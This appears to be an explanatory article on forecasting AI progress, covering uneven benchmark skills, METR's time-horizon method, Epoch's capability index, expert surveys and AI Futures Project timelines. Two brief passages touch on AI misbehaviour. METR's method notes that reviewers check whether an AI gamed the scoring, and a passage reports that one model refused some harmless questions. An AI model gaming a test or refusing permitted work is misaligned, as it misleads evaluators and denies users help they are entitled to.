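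If skills improve together because they draw on shared abilities, a forecaster can treat gains on tested skills as good evidence about untested ones. If they improve together because companies train each of them, the gains are evidence mainly about the skills companies choose to train, and the broad trend lasts only as long as companies keep paying for each part of it. The existing evidence fits something in between, with pretraining producing gains shared across skills and later training stages producing more specialised ones.

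### Uneven abilities in 2026

Recent models' skills can diverge even as the general trend continues. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score per model, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a general score two points lower than Astra's. Someone choosing between them for software engineering by general score would have picked the weaker model.

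The six points between Astra's two scores correspond to perhaps three or four months of progress, based on the rise in the general index from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, to 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025. The lead on the general index didn't last long. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

Specialisation can persist across generations, though. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software than their general scores implied. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. These indexes compare models with each other, so a higher score in mathematics than in software doesn't mean a model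 is closer to human mathematicians than to human programmers.

A new model can get worse at one part of a task while improving at the rest. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office assignments, which means Astra would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's, but its presentation was worse.

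#### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Much larger differences appear between text and images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Every one had been answered incorrectly at least once by an earlier model, so the benchmark measures weaknesses rather than typical performance. The researchers then tested 18 models, sampling six answers to each question.

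The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, they succeeded on 86% of groups on average. This stricter rule widened small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

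The penalty was still milder than in the ten-step example. If GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of getting each answer right had been an independent 97.8%, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Forecasters who multiply average success rates along a chain of steps can therefore be too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about tasks that involve the model's weaknesses.

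Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). This is partly because more than half of the questions included pictures, but models were also more likely to get a question wrong if it had a picture. Under the 16-answer rule, the nine best models scored 83% to 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation and 62% to 90% on vision.

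When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score in mathematics and symbol manipulation rose from 55% to 98%, while its score in vision rose only from 67% to 70%. A forecaster who expected longer reasoning to improve all benchmarks by similar amounts would have greatly overestimated the gain in vision.

Human testers were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while the models showed the opposite order. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A current model that can follow a difficult chain of logic may still be unable to count the mugs on a table, though a person who can follow the logic can almost certainly count the mugs.

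## How are many benchmarks joined into a single trend?

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a long trend. Early systems all score close to zero, and within a few years the best systems score close to 100%, a stage researchers call *saturation*. At both extremes, the scores hide differences between systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for example, which leaves later models almost no room to score higher.

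Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster. They wanted a way to compare models as different as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Comparing future models is even harder. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of the AI systems of 2035, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

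Forecasters need a common scale for old and new systems and for easy and hard tests. METR ranks tasks by how long people take to do them, while Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from AI systems' scores. METR's chart is especially influential among forecasters. *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

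### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's first set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking the only shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a program to convert data to a different format after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. A third, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

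The method has five steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
2. The AI attempts each task six to eight times, with software that lets it use tools such as a command line. A program scores every attempt, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI gamed the scoring.
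3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which this curve crosses 50% is the AI's time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 has a simple formula. If people need time t for a task, then

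odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance.

Suppose an invented AI makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths:

| Human time | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 65% | 64% |
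| 4 hours | 7 | 35% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 15% | 15% |

The best fit has a horizon of two hours and a β of about 0.84. None of the tasks takes two hours, so the horizon is read from the fitted curve. If a successor released a year later has a horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. METR uses the formula

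horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the invented AI, the 80% horizon is 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.84), or about 23 minutes. That is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

Some users would prefer a horizon at 99% reliability. In the example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, far below the shortest task in the table. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

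### What does a two-hour horizon mean?

METR uses "time horizon" to mean the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An AI with a two-hour horizon may succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts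 at one task are therefore much weaker evidence than single attempts at eight different tasks.

The human times come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues used problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

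METR does not count a long list of short tasks as one long task, so tests like the hundred-question arithmetic test in Cotra's comparison would not qualify. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From seven months to less than four

In the original measurements, horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that horizons had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Because o3 was well above the trend line, they suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported that idea at first.

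METR revised the measurements in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Doubling time | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

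The first row hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023. The other rows show faster growth on the new tasks, although the two columns cover mostly the same AI models. Estimates fell for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5), which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, so the faster figure is probably the better one, but part of the apparent acceleration since the first paper came from changing the test.

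In another update, published on November 20, 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that need judgement, on which models were weaker.

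Over 24 months, the time horizon grows about 11-fold (2^(24/7)) at the original rate and about 100-fold (2^(24/3.6)) at the November rate. The last column below applies each rate to a model with an eight-hour horizon. METR counts 167 hours as a working month.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Eight-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original paper) | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 86 hours |
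| 4.3 months (January 2026, since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | 380 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10-fold | 100-fold | 810 hours |
| 2.9 months (January 2026, since 2024) | 17-fold | 300-fold | 2,400 hours |

After two years, the model would thus handle tasks about half a working month long at the slowest growth rate, and more than a working year long at the fastest. The January figures use the same tasks and differ only in the starting year, so the choice of starting year matters as much as any of the data.

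All these forecasts assume exponential growth. METR defends this assumption by noting that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects curves that level off, such as the one Ge and colleagues fitted, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but growth could still level off.

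### A scale without a stopwatch

Most benchmarks have no human times. The "Rosetta Stone" scale of Ho and colleagues can include them anyway, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for the ECI. A model's score depends on the difference between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The number s is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. When a model's capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the expected score is 50%. The researchers estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores.

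This works because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. Take three invented models and two invented benchmarks, each with a steepness of 1:

| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 50% | no score |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| Late model | no score | 50% |

The natural logarithm of the odds is 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%. The middle model is therefore 2 units above the early one on the older benchmark, and the late model is 2 units above the middle one on the newer benchmark. This puts the late model 4 units above the early one, although they have no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts that the early model would score 2% on the newer benchmark and the late model 98% on the older one, so neither benchmark would be much good for comparing these two models.

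Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a score of 50% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1 would rise to 63% in one year and 75% in two. A score of 98% would rise only to 98.8% in a year.

On the ECI, which uses different units, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5.2, released 15 months later, scores 174, a gain of about 19 points a year. This rate is rough because it comes from only two models, but it gives some idea of how much time a gap of a few points represents.

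The units have no meaning of their own. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside them, but this makes the result harder to interpret. An employer can't tell from a score of 174 what work to give a model. A time horizon of 12 hours is easier to interpret, even with METR's caveats.

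#### The two scales are closely related

Taking logarithms of METR's formula gives

log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

This has the same form as the formula for the index, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on the time people need, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the AI systems' results.

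An index that rises by the same number of points each year can therefore describe the same progress as a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. When progress looks "linear" on one chart and "exponential" on another, the difference may be only in the units.

*BRIDGE* (2026) tested the connection on METR's tasks by estimating each task's difficulty from AI results and comparing it with the logarithm of human time. A straight line fitted well, accounting for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a steady gain of one unit a year would make horizons grow about 2.26-fold a year. *BRIDGE* then used the line to estimate human times for tasks without exact ones, such as those in SWE-bench Verified.

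### How reliable are the human times?

METR's long tasks matter most for current models, but they have the weakest human data. In its January 2026 set, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all tasks in that set relied on an expert's estimate.

There are also few long tasks that the best models fail, so METR has little information about the task length at which their success rate drops to 50%. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours, which was considerably narrower than the interval from the original tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally, because the task set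 was nearly saturated.

The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon rises but the slope of the line changes little, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the November rate and eight at the original rate.

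Excluding failed human attempts is another source of error. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original set, only 286 succeeded, and METR calculated times from those alone because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone works on a task for ten hours and fails, that is some evidence that it takes more than ten hours. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. In the opposite direction, METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job, where they already know the background.

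METR's doubling time would be too long if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easier ones, so recent models would get horizons that are too short, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and asked METR to provide it.

### Is every tenfold step equally hard?

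A rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same on METR's chart as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI by letting the data determine the shape of the difficulty curve, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

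An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model's success rate falls evenly, on a logarithmic scale of task length, from 55% on 3-minute tasks to 45% on 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 9 minutes. A model that scores five percentage points higher throughout has a horizon of 30 minutes, more than three times as long. If success instead falls from 75% on 30-minute tasks to 25% on 5-hour tasks, the horizon is about 95 minutes, and the same five points raise it to about two hours, an increase of only a quarter.

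On all twelve measures, the new curves predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight line did. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are largely from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes estimates of what current systems can do.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates horizons, so its method doesn't create the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes. After they stretched the scale to match METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's, with a correlation close to 1. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how fast software ability has grown, even though the minutes on its axis are misleading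 over part of the range.

The flat stretch is also a reason for caution about forecasts of very long tasks. The longest tasks in the January set take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond that. If difficulty flattens again between one-week and ten-week tasks, models could cross that range very quickly. If it rises more steeply, horizons could grow more slowly even while models' underlying ability keeps improving at the same rate.

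### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

The January revision showed that a moderate change in the tasks could shorten the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Switching to another benchmark can change it more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

They suspect that the human times explain part of this. The times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. This familiarity probably saves proportionally more time on easy problems, since an outsider would be slow to get started on them. Weaker models solve mainly the easy problems, so their horizons come out too short, and the rise from them to newer models looks too steep.

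*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method outside software, to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. It found the method useful for ranking models. A second formula, in which success falls exponentially with human time, gave similar rankings and horizons of roughly the same size. But the paper warns that the horizons depend on whose times are used, the kind of problem, and which attempts are available for each model. Horizons from different subjects therefore shouldn't go on one trend line unless someone has checked that the human times are comparable.

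The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks, but it can link old and new benchmarks incorrectly. In the example with three models, the estimated distance between the early and late models depended on the middle model's score of 12% on the newer benchmark. Suppose its developer had trained it on similar questions and it scored 27% instead. The newer benchmark would seem easier, and the estimated distance would shrink from 4 units to 3, although neither the early nor the late model had changed. Many models link most of Epoch AI's benchmarks, so one unusual score distorts the result less. But if most developers start preparing for the same new benchmark, the errors all go in the same direction, and adding more models doesn't correct them.

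## How are forecasts of general milestones made?

METR's chart shows what length of task an AI can handle, but no point on it corresponds to matching people at everything, so forecasters need more than the trend line to predict when AI will reach a general milestone. Some ask experts or post questions on public forecasting platforms. Others estimate how much computation human-level AI would take, or extend a capability trend to the level they believe the milestone requires.

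### Surveys of researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of specialists by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. For the 50% chance, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean by decades.

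A larger series of surveys began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Grace and colleagues repeated the main questions in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, though only some of them received each question. The question about every *task* (HLMI) went to 1,714 people, and 774 others answered one about every *occupation* (full automation of labour).

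Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement.

| Survey | 50% chance of automating every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation |
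|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complex task, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions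 were to consider only feasibility.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years in which the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it by set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues gave both versions equal weight. The headline date would have been about 2040 if they had used only the first version, or about 2057 if they had used only the second.

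The date 2047 is therefore a poor guide to what researchers firmly believe. The change since 2022 is better evidence, because the survey's wording stayed the same and, according to Grace and colleagues, adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the year after ChatGPT's release.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, the group behind the series, ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The most useful newer evidence is from a panel of experts and *superforecasters* (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that at least 264 panelists gave in April and May 2026.

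The institute's definition of AGI is much more precise than "every task". A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

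That assumption makes the date earlier. If there is an 80% chance that it happens at all, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if so, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but it is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though that survey's milestone included physical work.

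The AGI question is also partly about the panel's opinions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that an earlier question had a worse form of this problem. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability.

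Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey open to anyone interested in forecasting AI, in which the median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. People who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely, which may lead them to expect it sooner. The milestone also excludes physical work, so differences of opinion probably explain only part of the gap between 2030 and 2047.

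### When a general milestone is a list of narrow tests

Anyone can make predictions on a forecasting platform and revise them as news arrives. But the platform has to decide when an event has happened, so its question writers replace "general AI" with tests. On the platform Metaculus, a question about the first "weakly general" AI requires one system to do four things:

- pass for human in a typed conversation, at the standard of the silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize;
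- solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs everyday knowledge to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Each is a narrow capability, and AI did not reach them together. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three of the four, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the conversation, leaving only the Atari game. Three models passing one test each would not satisfy the question, though a newer model could probably pass all three.

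The milestone is reached only when a system passes the last test. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests by a certain year. The chance that it passes all four is 41%. Once it has passed three, the chance rises to 80%, although nobody has learned anything about the fourth. The forecast still appears to be about general intelligence, but it now depends only on the remaining test, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. That test allows a hundred hours of play, or 21.6 million frames, which is about a ninth of what researchers normally allowed their Atari programs. The developer of a large general system also has little commercial reason to try it. The date could therefore be late for reasons unrelated to how general AI is.

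It was also hard to foresee which test AI would pass last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the conversation was the hardest because it was the only test in which people try to make the system fail. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on another platform, someone betting against it cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. The Metaculus forecast was October 2025 when that market opened.

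A test can also stop being run before any system passes it. Metaculus had separate questions on two of the contests its list draws on, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) and *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (2018). It resolved both as "ambiguous", so forecasters got no result from either.

A harder version of the question includes a two-hour conversation in which judges can send images and audio and try to expose the machine. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of that question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, and its expected date was 2036 in April 2026. Harder tests bring the question closer to what people mean by general AI, but the answer still depends on whichever requirement takes longest to meet.

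### How much computation would human-level AI need?

Another approach is to estimate from the human brain how much computation intelligence requires, then forecast when developers will have that much. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec did this in 1988 by estimating how many operations the brain performs each second. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he first forecast AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method and forecast AGI for the late 2020s.

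In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to *train* a system like the brain. She also allowed for better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. The *effective computation* is the actual computation multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Her median date was 2050.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts the improvement at 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%, largely on the basis of one paper about an image-recognition program. Suppose that human-level AI needs a million times today's effective computation and that actual computation triples every year. With 30% better algorithms each year, effective computation grows 3.9-fold a year and reaches the target in about ten years. With a 200% gain, it grows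 ninefold a year and gets there in a little over six. (The target and the growth in actual computation are invented.)

Later models added a feedback loop in which AI takes over some of the work of improving AI. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave a date of 2040, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computation and algorithms. Such models use well-measured trends in spending and hardware, but they still need an estimate of how much computation is enough for human-level AI. Nobody can check that estimate before human-level AI exists, and the brain may be a bad guide to how much computation a computer needs.

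### From a capability trend to a milestone

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, thinks benchmarks are now better evidence than the brain. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress from April 2025. Its AI Futures Model starts with a narrow trend, METR's time horizons, and ends with dates for very general milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
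- A *superhuman AI researcher* can also do the rest of AI research. It matches the best human researcher in *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. This is what the group means by AGI.
- An *artificial superintelligence* exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, again in nearly every kind of mental work.

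To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters extend METR's trend and guess what horizon such a system would have. They then adjust for factors that could change the trend, such as slower growth in computation or faster progress from AI that helps with research. They run many simulations with different values for these inputs to get a range of dates. For the later stages, they estimate how quickly automated coding leads to automated research, and how quickly AI then improves itself. They describe their step from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough, so their AGI dates deserve less trust than their coding dates.

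The forecasters also expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. They reason that some future AI will beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a horizon longer than one person's working life would be enough, and that ordinary exponential growth can reach that. The objection seems logically right, though doublings could still get faster for other reasons.

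#### Changing the required horizon

Until April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. He then lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), so at four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

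The next table shows how this guess interacts with the others. The starting point is an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the best figure when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, and a working year is 2,000 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Months at 5.5 per doubling | Months at 4 per doubling | Months if doublings speed up |
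|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.0 | 66 | 48 | 29 |
| 1 year | 10.4 | 57 | 42 | 27 |

If doublings speed up this much, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, and requiring a three-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon changes the forecast by only two months. The shape of the trend affects the forecast far more than the required horizon does, and the forecasters say people strongly disagree about that shape.

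In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In the table, that change saves 18 months for a three-year horizon, and lowering the requirement saves another six. So about a quarter of those 24 months comes from one person's impression of one model, and the rest from measured progress. Kokotajlo's actual median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

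#### Coding speed-up and revenue

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that the original method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They kept time horizons as one method and added two others.

Their favourite method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

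The weakest input is now the estimate of present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The average answer in an April survey of Anthropic staff was 4, but employees may well overestimate. The next table keeps the five-month doubling time and varies the other two numbers. The full AI Futures Model puts an automated coder's uplift at 32.

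| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated coder at an uplift of 20 | Automated coder at an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | August 2030 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 | January 2028 |

Changing the threshold moves the date by about four months, while changing the present level of uplift moves it by more than two and a half years. Researchers can improve their measurements of today's uplift, which they can't do for the horizon of an automated coder.

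The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relation and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. No particular revenue figure clearly indicates that a company has an automated coder, either.

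All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found reassuring. But he chose the inputs for all three, so the methods are less independent than they look. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Their median dates for the automated coder were still far apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

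#### The November revision

Three months later, the group changed its forecasts again after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

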